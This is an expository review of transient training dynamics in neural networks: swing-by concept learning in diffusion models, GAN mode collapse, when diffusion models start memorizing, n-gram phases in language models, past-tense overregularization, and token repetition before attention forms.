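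The familiar kind of image a generator falls back on depends on how much the image changes when one concept changes, which Park and colleagues call concept signal. If the circles differ greatly in size but the red and blue are similar shades, a model asked for a small blue circle at first produces a small red one. If the colors contrast and the sizes are similar, it produces a large blue one. Park and colleagues call this "concept memorization", although the model is reproducing a class of image, not copying particular images.

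### Swing-by dynamics

*Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2024) reduces the problem to one that can be analyzed mathematically. In its structured identity mapping task, a point stands for a request, and the network should return the same point. With two concepts, one cluster of training points lies at distance $\mu_1$ along the first axis and another at distance $\mu_2$ along the second. A larger distance stands for a stronger concept signal. The test point $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ combines the two concepts and is far from every training point.

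A one-layer linear network learns each axis independently, and its output moves to the test point without turning back. A second layer makes the axes interact. Yang and colleagues analyze a symmetric two-layer network, $f(x) = UU^Tx$, which multiplies its input by a single matrix $W = UU^T$. If the first axis is size and the second is color, $w_{11}$ sets how much the input's size affects the output's size, $w_{22}$ does the same for color, and $w_{12}$ sets how much each affects the other. The correct solution is $w_{11} = w_{22} = 1$ and $w_{12} = 0$.

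During training, the leak changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw_{12}}{dt} = w_{12}\left[(a_1 + a_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}w_{11}(3a_1 + a_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}w_{22}(3a_2 + a_1)\right]$$

Here $a_i$ is the variance of the training points along axis $i$ within a cluster plus, with two concepts, $\mu_i^2/2$. The first term makes the leak grow, and the other two suppress it. The direct weights follow nearly the same S-shaped curve as the modes in the previous section:

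$$\frac{dw_{ii}}{dt} = 2a_i w_{ii}(1 - w_{ii}) - (a_1 + a_2)w_{12}^2$$

Suppose size has the stronger signal, with $\mu_1 = 2$ and $\mu_2 = 1$, and the clusters are very tight, so $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = 0.5$. While all the weights are tiny, $w_{11}$ grows at a rate of 4, the leak at 2.5 and $w_{22}$ at 1. If the direct weights start at 0.01 and the leak at 0.009, the equations give roughly the following values.

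| Time | Leak $w_{12}$ | Color weight $w_{22}$ | Size output (target 2) | Color output (target 1) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 0.076 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 2.2 |
| 1.8 | 0.090 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 3.5 | 0.025 | 0.06 | 2.02 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.44 | 2.00 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.98 | 2.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

At first, both outputs move toward the target, as if the network were learning the new combination, but most of the early color output comes from the leak. The circle turns slightly blue because the request was for something small. Once $w_{11}$ passes about 0.77, the suppression outweighs the growth and the leak starts to shrink. The color output falls, and the network's answer approaches the trained cluster with the right size and the wrong color. It turns back toward the right answer when $w_{22}$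 grows. The error on the unseen combination therefore falls, rises and falls again, although Yang and colleagues found that the training loss fell steadily throughout.

The swing depends on the starting weights. If the leak starts negative, it pushes the color output away from the target from the beginning, so there is no early progress to lose. The effect is weaker when the data have many dimensions. With more than two concepts, several rounds of growth and suppression can occur, although Yang and colleagues had to select random seeds to get clear examples.

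They then trained diffusion models on images of circles, with three of the four combinations of size and color in the training set, and used a classifier to read the size and color of each generated image. The outputs for small blue circles moved toward the class with the stronger signal and then moved back, and the error fell, rose and fell again, as predicted. Changing the contrast between red and blue could reverse which concept the models learned first. These results are good evidence that the simple task captures the behavior, at least for single circles in 32-by-32-pixel images. They are weaker evidence about the mechanism, because the researchers compared outputs and did not identify a leak that grows and then shrinks inside the diffusion model.

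### Combinations that stay wrong

A generator may be able to draw a new combination before an ordinary prompt produces it. Park and colleagues tested checkpoints by adding the internal vector for "blue" partway through the network, or by exaggerating the color values in the prompt. Either method produced small blue circles from about step 6,000 in all five runs, while ordinary prompts worked only from about step 8,000, and only in some runs. Replacing the prompt-processing part of an earlier checkpoint with the same part from a late one also worked from about step 6,000. So toward the end of the period when the generator falls back on memorized outputs, it seems to be able to make the new image already but still has to learn to connect the prompt to that ability.

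A prompt may never come to trigger an image that the model is able to generate. Park and colleagues trained a model on CelebA face photographs but left out women wearing hats. After 2 million steps, prompts for women wearing hats still mostly produced women without them, even though intervening on the model's internals had produced the right images since about step 500,000. Vague captions can have a similar effect. As the researchers removed the word "red" from more captions of red triangles, the output for "blue triangle" shifted from blue through purple to red.

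The variety of the training set also matters. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models on colored shapes, varying the number of colors per shape while keeping the number of images at about 15,000. When each shape appeared in two colors on average, the finished models got about 40% of the unseen pairings right. With four colors per shape they got between 59% and 100% right, and with six or more they got all of them right. Adding images of the same pairings did not consistently improve the results. More pairings did not help with one combination of skills, shape and number of objects.

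*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) offers a partial explanation for why some models succeed and others fail. The models that could draw scenes with more objects than they were trained on had "local" noise predictions, in which each part of the image depended on only a few pixels and a few parts of the request. Forcing a failing model to work this way made it succeed. More training is therefore not the only way to stop a model from falling back on memorized outputs, and sometimes it isn't enough.

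### Mode collapse in adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real. The training program alternately adjusts the discriminator to raise the following quantity and the generator to lower it:

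$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

If $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ and $p_G(x)$ are how often an image occurs in the real data and in the generator's output, the best discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_G(x)}$$

Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) explain in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* that a generator facing a fixed discriminator does best by producing only the image the discriminator scores highest, whatever random numbers the generator receives. Variety isn't rewarded, so each generator update is a small step toward collapse. The generator can succeed with one convincing output until the discriminator learns to reject it.

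Suppose the real data consist of eight equally common images and the generator produces only one of them. The best discriminator gives that image a score of $\frac{1/8}{1/8 + 1}$, or about 0.11, and gives the other seven a score of 1. The generator can now lower its loss by moving all its output to one of those seven, and the discriminator then has to adjust again. If the generator produced all eight equally often, every score would be 0.5, and shifting its output among them would not lower its loss. But alternating updates don't necessarily reach that balance. Metz and colleagues compare the situation to rock-paper-scissors, where two players who keep adjusting to each other's last move can cycle forever.

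They demonstrated this with eight small clusters of points spaced evenly around a ring of radius 2. Each cluster was a two-dimensional Gaussian (bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.02. The generator put nearly all its output on one cluster at a time and moved around the ring without ever settling. *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) replaces the generator with a set of movable particles and reports that, on the same ring, they either quickly split up and cover all eight clusters or stay together and move from cluster to cluster indefinitely.

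At any one checkpoint, the rotating generator looks like a model with a fixed output. Over the course of training, the collapse persists while the favored output changes. A researcher who tracked only the first favorite might conclude that the problem had gone away, so it is better to measure the variety of outputs at each checkpoint.

Metz and colleagues proposed a remedy called unrolling, which simulates several future discriminator updates before each generator update. The generator's gradient then accounts for the discriminator's response, so the generator gains less by concentrating on one output. With ten simulated updates, the generator quickly spread its outputs over the whole ring. On a harder test with 1,000 combinations of handwritten digits, a GAN with a very small discriminator covered about 31 combinations without unrolling and 327 with it. GANs do not always collapse, and reasonably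 sized ones covered all 1,000 combinations without unrolling.

GAN training differs from swing-by dynamics because the generator's loss changes every time the discriminator does, so the generator can take many steps that each lower the current loss and still make no overall progress. In the identity mapping task, the loss is fixed, and its minimum also gives the right answer for the unseen combination. The detour there arises because the network learns the strong concept first, and it normally ends when the weak one catches up. In unlucky cases, a large early leak suppresses the weak concept's weight before it can grow, and the network stays stuck.

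### When diffusion models start copying

A diffusion model trained with a fixed loss can also end up copying its training images. Its noisy training inputs are all made from those images, so a model that minimized its training loss perfectly would reproduce them. Whether a model generalizes or copies therefore depends partly on when training stops.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured when diffusion models start copying their training images, using between 128 and 32,768 small grayscale faces from CelebA. Their standard model began producing good new faces after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began at about 300 steps per training image, so a model trained on 1,000 faces would start copying around step 300,000, and one trained on 10,000 around step 3 million.

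Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay before copying to the tendency of neural networks to learn smooth functions before jagged ones. A fairly smooth rule for removing noise can capture what all faces have in common. Copying requires a separate sharp feature around each training image, and these features take longer to learn when there are more images. The delay was still proportional to the number of images when every step used the whole training set, so it can't be explained just by each image being used less often in a larger set.

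Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same proportionality in larger image models and in a diffusion model for text. They also trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 faces and had both generate images from the same noise. Before the models began copying their training images, their outputs were nearly identical, which is hard to explain if the early images were disguised copies. Afterward, the outputs diverged, and each model's images came to resemble its own training set. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026), a review, describes generalization as a transient phase that ends when memorization begins.

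Diffusion models can also overapply common patterns after they learn to generalize but before they fully memorize their training data. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, trained models on 20,000 unique strings from an artificial grammar in which some rules were much more common than others. The models first learned to use the rules in the right proportions. As copying began, they overused the common rules and underused the rare ones, and they reproduced strings made of common parts earliest. With 10,000 CelebA faces, the generated faces also became more typical before full memorization. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues call this the "slop" phase. It lasted longer in smaller models, which is a problem for developers who choose a small model to avoid copying. Stopping training when the error on held-out data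 starts to rise generally avoids the phase, but the phase can begin so soon afterward that widely spaced checkpoints miss the gap.

*A dynamical systems view of training generative models and the memorization phenomenon* (2026) argues that copying training images is a collapse-like process, modified by the way the model learns to remove noise. If so, diffusion models and GANs are more alike than one would expect from their training methods. The timing still differs, since copying appears late in training and large training sets delay it.

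In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) consider it largely settled that big diffusion models rarely copy training images because their training sets are so large that developers stop training long before copying would begin. They think the harder question is what the models learn before then. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the generated images as a group became more similar to the real ones during training, then less similar, then more similar again. This happened whether they compared the images with the training set or with held-out images, so ordinary overfitting can't explain it. They tested whether the model was learning to remove different levels of noise at different times, but found no clear pattern. They did not see the effect in similar experiments on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and its cause is still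 unknown.

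## Common words, word pairs and over-general grammar rules

Early in training, language models move toward their constant solution, which is to predict each token at its overall frequency whatever the input. They then move toward the frequencies of word pairs, and only later make good use of longer passages. Networks that learn English verbs can also overapply a grammar rule and produce forms such as "goed". Children do this too, and psychologists and linguists have argued since the 1980s about whether the two do it for the same reason.

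### Counting words and word pairs

An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ words. Suppose the sentence "the dog chased the cat and the dog barked" is the whole training text. Three of its nine words are "the", so the unigram probability of "the" is 3/9. A bigram probability also depends on the previous word. "Dog" follows "the" in two cases out of three, so its bigram probability after "the" is 2/3. In general, an n-gram probability depends on the previous $n-1$ words:

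$$P(w_i \mid w_{i-n+1}, \dots, w_{i-1}) = \frac{\text{count}(w_{i-n+1}, \dots, w_i)}{\text{count}(w_{i-n+1}, \dots, w_{i-1})}$$

The most probable word after "chased the" depends on how much of the context the count includes.

| Context used | Most probable next word | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none (unigram) | the | 0.33 |
| "the" (bigram) | dog | 0.67 |
| "chased the" (trigram) | cat | 1.00 |

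Researchers often measure how close a model's predictions are to such probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a reference distribution $P$ and a model's predictions $Q$, it is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \log_2 \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two are identical and grows when $Q$ gives too little probability to words that are likely under $P$. In the example, the bigram probabilities after "the" are 2/3 for "dog" and 1/3 for "cat", while their unigram probabilities are 2/9 and 1/9. A model that predicted from unigrams would give each word a third of its bigram probability, so the divergence would be $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. (KL divergence isn't a true distance, because swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the result.)

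### The frequency phases in language models

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, four models went through a word-frequency, or unigram, phase. Two were transformers, GPT-2 and BERT, and two were LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Chang and Bergen measured how far each model's predictions were from unigram and bigram probabilities throughout training.

The bigram divergence also fell during the unigram phase, mostly because matching word frequencies brings a model somewhat closer to the bigram probabilities. But the models kept approaching the bigram probabilities while moving away from the unigram ones, which is the evidence for a separate bigram phase. Later they moved away from the bigram probabilities as well.

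During the unigram phase, a model can get worse at predicting rare words. In Chang and Bergen's study, an untrained model gave each token a probability of about 1 in 30,000. A model that has learned word frequencies will give a lower probability than that to a word that makes up only one in a million tokens. Their LSTM, for example, predicted "lollipop" worse than chance before it learned to predict it well. They also found that frequency alone explained over 90% of the variation in when a model learned a word, compared with about 1% for children. The models learned words like "the" and "and" first, while children started with words like "mommy" and "ball".

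An LSTM reads words in order, so we would expect it to rely on neighboring words. GPT-2 and BERT had no built-in preference for neighbors and had to learn what positions in a text mean, yet they went through the same phases. This suggests that the phases depend more on the prediction task than on the architecture.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen tested that idea more broadly in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and GPT-2 models trained on a different text collection. They also trained 18 small models, six each of Pythia's transformer design, Mamba and RWKV. Mamba and RWKV are alternatives to the transformer that carry forward a running summary of the text. The test words came from sentences that were not in any of the training data.

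For every checkpoint, they calculated how strongly the model's log-probabilities for the test words correlated with n-gram log-probabilities, for $n$ from 1 to 5. In all the models, the correlation peaked first for $n = 1$, then for $n = 2$, and so on up to 5, although the timing varied. Larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 models went through them later. The 18 small models saw the same text in the same order, and from step 80 onward their predictions correlated with each other at 0.93 or more, even across architectures.

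Longer n-grams contain shorter ones, so Michaelov and colleagues also fitted a regression to separate their effects:

$$\log p_{\text{model}}(w) \approx \beta_1 \log p_{\text{1-gram}}(w) + \beta_5 \log p_{\text{5-gram}}(w) + \beta_s\, s(w)$$

Here $s(w)$ measures how similar the word's meaning is to that of the words before it. The unigram coefficient rose sharply at first while the 5-gram coefficient stayed near or slightly below zero. The unigram coefficient then fell as the 5-gram coefficient rose, before both leveled off. When the unigram coefficient peaked, the three predictors together explained 86% to 98% of the variation in a model's log-probabilities. This share later fell the most in the largest models, but never below 50%.

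Simple statistics describe the outputs well in the regression, but this doesn't show that the network computes those statistics internally. The evidence for Mamba and RWKV is limited to small models trained on about 2 billion tokens. Still, the results are consistent across so many designs and sizes that they are hard to attribute to one architecture.

Ordinary text also makes it hard to tell whether a model is relying on word frequencies, because a frequent word is often the right answer anyway. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by drawing tokens at random according to their unigram or bigram probabilities in Pythia's training data, then measuring the loss of Pythia checkpoints on the resulting text. No predictor can beat the unigram frequencies on random unigram text, so a model should do well on it when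 it relies on those frequencies and worse when it predicts tokens as it would in real sentences.

Loss reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, first on the unigram text and then on the bigram text. It then rose until about step 1,024, as expected if the models were relying less on these statistics. The random seed made very little difference.

After that, the loss fell again. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, in which a model learns a task or pattern from its prompt without changing its parameters. Early checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter model had about the same loss at every position in the artificial text, while at later checkpoints the loss fell as the text went on. The later checkpoints were probably learning the unusual statistics from the text itself. A low loss on random text can therefore mean either that a model has learned only frequencies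 or that it can adapt to them.

### Why common patterns come first

The softmax formula helps explain this order. Suppose a network has an output bias $b_w$ for each word $w$. The gradient of the average loss with respect to this bias is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_w} = \bar{p}_w - f_w$$

where $\bar{p}_w$ is the model's average probability for the word and $f_w$ is the word's frequency. Every position in the batch contributes to this gradient. Now suppose another adjustable number affects the logit of $w$ only when the previous word is $v$. Its gradient is

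$$f_v\left(\bar{p}_{w \mid v} - f_{w \mid v}\right)$$

The extra factor $f_v$ is the share of positions where this context occurs. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of a text, "of" makes up 3%, and "the" follows "of" a quarter of the time. In an untrained model that gives every word almost no probability, the gradient has a size of about 0.05 for the overall frequency of "the" and about 0.0075 for "the" after "of". For a four-word context that occurs once in a million positions, the gradient can't be larger than 0.000001.

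Once the model's average probability for "the" matches the word's frequency, the first gradient is zero. The gradient for "the" after "of" is still about 0.006, so the model learns that pair next. These ratios don't precisely predict learning speed, because a real network reuses its parameters across many contexts and most language models train with optimizers that adjust the step size for each parameter separately.

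Belrose and colleagues offer a more general argument, based on moments. A first-order moment is the average of one input feature, a second-order moment describes how two features vary together, and so on. If $x$ is a single input feature with mean $\mu$ and the loss is a smooth function of it, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x)] = L(\mu) + \frac{L''(\mu)}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^2] + \frac{L'''(\mu)}{6}\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^3] + \dots$$

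The denominators grow very quickly, so the higher-order terms should contribute little at the start of training. As the network learns, its derivatives start to line up with patterns in the data, and the later terms can become important. This is an intuition, not a proof, because it assumes the derivatives are well behaved at the start.

The same argument applies to text because n-gram frequencies are also moments. Suppose one feature is 1 when the first word is "of", another is 1 when the second word is "the", and both are otherwise 0. Their product is 1 only for "of the", so the average of the product is the frequency of that pair. Belrose and colleagues prove this correspondence for sequences of any length.

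They also tested the order in image classifiers. They edited images of one class so that their average pixel values, and the way pixel values vary together, matched those of another class. An edited airplane could still look like an airplane to a person. After about 1,000 training steps, one classifier assigned more than 40% of the edited images to the class whose statistics they matched, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Later in training, classifiers became much less sensitive to these edits.

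### The past-tense network

Most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed". Marcus (1996), in *Why do children say “breaked”?*, counts about 180 exceptions, such as "sing" and "sang". He points out that parents almost never add "-ed" to an irregular verb, so children who say "singed" for "sang" can't just be imitating them. Children also add the ending to invented verbs, such as "rick", which they turn into "ricked".

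Psychologists call this error overregularization. It often follows a period of correct use, so a child may say "went", later sometimes say "goed", and eventually settle on "went". A plot of accuracy against age dips in the middle, a pattern known as U-shaped learning. The traditional explanation was that the child first memorizes words and then discovers a rule.

In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) argued that a network could produce the same pattern without storing any explicit rule. Their network converted the sounds of a verb into 460 on-or-off features, each describing three sounds in a row. A single layer of weights connected these to 460 features for the past-tense form. They first trained the network for ten passes on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, then added 410 less common verbs and trained it for 190 more passes.

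The network did well on the common irregular verbs during the first ten passes. Its performance on them dropped when the new verbs were added, and until about pass 30 their regularized forms were stronger than the correct ones. The correct forms then gradually recovered.

Rumelhart and McClelland used a smaller network to show why this happens. Its task had 18 patterns, 17 of which followed a rule. They first trained it on the exception and one regular pattern until it got about 90% of the output features right, then added the other 16. After ten passes through the full set, the network applied the rule to the exception, and it took hundreds of passes to handle the exception reliably again.

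All the patterns used the same connections, and 17 of every 18 examples pushed those connections toward the rule. Because the training method changed weights only when an output was wrong, the network adapted to the exception only after it had nearly stopped making mistakes on the regular patterns. A large class overwhelms a small one in an image classifier in much the same way.

In an influential 1988 critique, Pinker and Prince objected that the dip came from a sudden change in the training data, as Kirov and Cotterell recount in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018). The figures support the objection. Irregular verbs made up 80% of the training set for the first ten passes and 20% afterward, and performance fell as soon as the mix changed.

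Rumelhart and McClelland had admitted that their schedule exaggerated how abruptly a child's vocabulary changes. In its defense, they argued that young children's vocabularies grow explosively, and that children can learn the past tense only of verbs they already know fairly well in the present. Pinker and Prince disputed this defense, citing evidence that the ratio of regular to irregular verbs in the speech children hear stays constant, and that the verbs young children use and understand are not mostly irregular at first. They also estimated that the network's strongest response was the correct form for only about 67% of verbs. Some of its errors, such as "ated" as the past tense of "eat", were unlike children's.

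### How often children overapply the rule

For several years this debate lacked good figures for how often children make the error. *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), by Marcus, Pinker and colleagues, analyzed 11,521 irregular past-tense utterances from 83 children. The median rate of overregularization was 2.5%, and the rate stayed roughly constant from age two into the school years.

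The data still gave some support for a U shape, since children used irregular forms correctly for a long period before their first error. But the 1986 network would predict more errors when regular verbs became more common in the speech of the children or their parents, and no such increase occurred. The errors began around the time that children started marking the past tense of regular verbs reliably and stopped saying things like "yesterday I walk". Marcus and colleagues proposed that children store irregular forms in memory and use the rule when they fail to retrieve one. This would also explain why children made fewer errors on irregular forms that their parents used often.

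A low overall rate does not rule out a period of heavy overregularization. If a child got half of all irregular verbs wrong for three months, and researchers recorded the child evenly over three years, the overall rate would be only about 4%. *More overregularizations after all* (2000) reports substantial periods of overregularization in three children followed over several years, one of whom, Abe, had much higher rates than the others. So the typical child probably makes few such errors, but some children seem to go through a phase of making many.

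Neither side has a complete account. McClelland and Patterson argue that accounts based on symbolic rules predict that children will acquire the regular past tense suddenly, when in fact they acquire it gradually. In *Quasiregularity and Its Discontents*, Seidenberg and Plaut (2014) reviewed the debate after 25 years and wrote that it was unclear who had won.

### Modern networks with unchanging training data

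Pinker and Prince's objection can be tested by keeping the training data fixed. Kirov and Cotterell trained an encoder-decoder network, a design from machine translation, on verbs from a list of 4,039, of which 168 were irregular. They trained it for 100 passes, each of which included every training verb once. The network learned nearly all of them and produced no blends like "ated".

Kirov and Cotterell did not clearly see an overall dip on irregular verbs, but their network went back and forth on some of them. It produced "clinged" on pass 5, "clung" on pass 11, "clinged" on pass 14, "clung" on pass 18 and "clinged" on pass 21, before "clung" came back. It also switched several times between "misled" and "misleaded". These reversals can't be due to a change in the training data. Some may reflect only small changes in probability, though, because the researchers recorded just the network's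 top answer.

Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained the same kind of network repeatedly with different random seeds. The networks learned regular verbs very quickly and irregular ones more slowly. After ten passes through the training data, they got an average of only 6.5% of the irregular verbs right. This looks more like learning a rule and then its exceptions than like a U-shaped curve, because the networks had no early period of handling irregular verbs well.

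They were mainly concerned with a different claim by Kirov and Cotterell, that the network treats invented verbs the way people do. For regular forms, the correlation between the networks' probabilities and people's choices ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 depending on the random seed. An older rule-based program fitted the human data better on most measures. The verb networks are therefore better evidence about how networks learn than about how children learn.

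Both studies gave every verb equal weight in training, which may partly explain the missing dip. In everyday speech, many irregular verbs are far more common than regular ones, and this would probably help a network learn them early.

Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, reports a U shape in a much simpler task with fixed training data. A network learned to reproduce a sine wave, except between $x = 0.55$ and $x = 0.70$, where the correct answer was 0.8 higher than the wave. Sabatelli measured the average difference between the network's output and the wave near the middle of this stretch, which was 0 if the network followed the rule and 0.8 if it had learned the exception. Averaged over 20 seeds, this difference reached about 0.65, fell to 0.43 and then approached 0.8. The drop was about 0.5 when exceptions made up 2.5% of the training examples, and nearly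 zero when they made up 40%.

Sabatelli interprets the early high score as partial learning of the exception, but a constant output would be a simpler explanation. The sine wave averages about −0.70 in the stretch where he measured the score, so a network that output 0 for every input would score about 0.70 without having learned anything about the exception. The network could have reached a version of the constant solution at the early peak, and the score could have fallen as it learned the wave for the first time.

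This would also explain why one of the three other curves in the study showed almost no dip. That curve averages about +0.48 in the same stretch, so a constant output near zero would score negatively at the start, leaving no early peak to fall from. Even so, the network's error on the exceptions rose several-fold while its error on the rest fell, so learning a rule can make a network temporarily worse at exceptions even when the data never change. The experiment is weaker evidence that the network first learned the exceptions and then lost them, and Kirov and Cotterell's results for individual verbs support that better.

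### Grammar in large language models

Large language models learn grammar from running text rather than lists of verbs, so common word pairs can interfere with grammatical rules. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) tested Pythia and GPT-2 models on word forms. It found that they preferred "is my" to "is mine", even where "mine" was correct, because "is my" is much more common in their training data. The study also describes a U-shaped pattern across model sizes, rather than over training. Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters did better than the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

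*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tracked how a model learned several grammatical patterns, with checkpoints every 100 steps. For irregular past participles, accuracy on held-out examples crossed successive thresholds between steps 500 and 1,400 but did not reach the highest one within the 2,000 steps studied. The model's internal vectors began to separate correct from incorrect forms early, so a model at this stage may have some information about an exception before it can use that information reliably.

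Models can also overgeneralize how verbs combine with other words. English speakers say "she broke the cup" but not "she fell the cup", even though a cup can both break and fall. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) trained models on edited text to find out what teaches models to avoid the second kind of sentence. It notes that the tendency to overgeneralize can be volatile during training, but leaves a systematic analysis to future work.

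In some Spanish verbs, the stem of the "I" form in the present tense, as in "digo" ("I say"), also appears throughout the present subjunctive, as in "diga". *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) tested people and transformers on invented verbs of this kind, and found that transformers extended the pattern too far while people used it too little. The study compared trained models, so it doesn't show whether more training would have ended this tendency.

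### Ignoring the input and ignoring exceptions

A model in the unigram phase makes nearly the same prediction after "yesterday she" as after "three blind". A network that produces "goed" uses far more of its input, and its only mistake is treating "go" as a regular verb. It keeps the stem and adds an ending that fits the stem's last sound, since "-ed" is pronounced differently in "walked", "sagged" and "patted".

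An overapplied rule is therefore harder to notice in an average score. For comparison with their network, Kirov and Cotterell used a rule-based program that never preferred an irregular form. It got every irregular verb wrong and still scored 96% on the training verbs. Researchers have to test exceptions separately to see these errors, whereas a unigram phase is visible in a model's predictions for almost any text.

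The two kinds of overapplication also end differently. A language model moves away from word frequencies almost everywhere, because context improves most predictions. Even so, Michaelov and colleagues found that models still gave common words somewhat too much probability late in training. A network that learns the past tense has to keep its rule, because the rule is right for most verbs and is the best guess for a new one. After training, Kirov and Cotterell's network still produced "throwed" for "throw", a verb it had not been trained on. It got "slung" right, probably because it had learned "flung" and "clung".

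## Repeating one token before attention has formed

A transformer can relate one part of a text to another only through its attention heads, and it has to learn which positions matter for each prediction. Gopalani and Hu studied small transformers that had not yet learned this. For a while the loss barely fell, and the networks mostly repeated one token. The repeated newlines from early Pythia checkpoints are probably the same behavior in larger models.

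### Adding neighboring numbers

Gopalani and Hu mainly used a task called moving-window sum. The first output is a copy of the first input. Each later output is the sum of the current input and the one before it, modulo 17 (the remainder after division by 17).

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 5 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| Sum | 5 | 5 + 14 = 19 | 14 + 9 = 23 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Correct output | 5 | 2 | 6 | 12 |

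The training sequences were longer, with 16 random inputs from 1 to 16, a separator token and then the 16 outputs.

The transformer had one attention layer with a single head. It began by giving each token a vector $h_i$ that encoded the token and its position. The head then added a weighted sum of the vectors up to that position:

$$h_i' = h_i + W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V h_j, \qquad A_{ij} = (W_K h_j)\cdot(W_Q h_i)$$

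Training adjusts the four matrices. The score $A_{ij}$ sets how much position $j$ contributes to position $i$, and all the scores together form the attention map. A feed-forward layer then processes each position separately, and an output layer produces the logits. Attention is therefore the only step that can bring two inputs together. (The formula leaves out biases and a normalization step.)

Most transformers pass the attention scores through a softmax. Gopalani and Hu left it out because earlier researchers had blamed the softmax for plateaus like this one. When they put it back, the plateau lasted longer, but the network still went through the same phase. The phase also occurred with more layers, more heads and a simpler optimizer.

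During the plateau, the network copied the first input correctly but did poorly on the other 15 outputs. (A network that copied the first input and answered 0 everywhere else would score about 12%.) Other tasks also had partial solutions like this. When the task was to rearrange a list in a given order, the network learned to copy the right numbers before it learned to put them in the right order.

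### Measuring repetition, collapse and attention

The repetition frequency is the share of outputs that are the same as the next output:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{number of neighboring pairs that match}}{n-1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of outputs, which form $n-1$ neighboring pairs. In the outputs 5, 2, 2, 2, two of the three pairs match, so the repetition frequency is 2/3. In correct answers to the moving-window task, the frequency averages about 6%.

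Representation collapse is a state in which the network's internal vectors, or hidden states, are nearly parallel. Gopalani and Hu measured it with the cosine similarity between the vectors at two output positions:

$$\text{COS}_{i,j} = \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers averaged it over all pairs of output positions except those involving the first position, which the network soon gets right.

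The attention progress measure is the share of attention that goes to the right places. If $\Omega$ is the set of position pairs that the task requires, such as the third output with the second and third inputs, then

$$\text{APM} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}|A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)}|A_{ij}|}$$

The repetition frequency is measured with greedy decoding, so it may exaggerate the problem, as with the Pythia newlines. After the first position, all 17 possible answers are almost equally common, so a network that had learned only these frequencies could produce a long run of one number. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on which logit is largest, so it is better evidence that the network treats different positions alike.

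### Progress during the plateau

The untrained network repeated itself very little. Within about 50 training steps, the repetition frequency rose to about 0.8 and the average cosine similarity to about 0.95. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss was still barely falling, but the attention progress measure rose noticeably, and repetition and similarity began to fall. Then the loss dropped suddenly. Over the whole of training, the attention measure rose from near 0 to near 0.8, much more gradually than accuracy did.

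Early progress in attention hardly affects the loss, partly because knowing only one of the two inputs barely narrows down the answer. Suppose the network has found one input, and it is 5. The other could be anything from 1 to 16, so the answer could be any of the 17 numbers from 0 to 16 except 5.

*Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) also reports hidden progress, on a different task. A small transformer had to produce a code when given a string and a two-character selector. Each string had $K$ possible codes, and the selector determined which one was correct. A model that ignores the selector can't get its loss below $\ln K$, or about 3.0 for 20 codes. The loss fell to almost exactly this value within a few hundred steps and usually stayed there for thousands.

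To find out when the selector began to matter, Sahasrabudhe shuffled the selectors among examples and checked whether the loss rose. On average, shuffling began to raise the loss about halfway through the period before the main drop in loss. Around that point, the model had not reached 80% accuracy on any of 200 sampled strings. Most of these results come from a single random seed.

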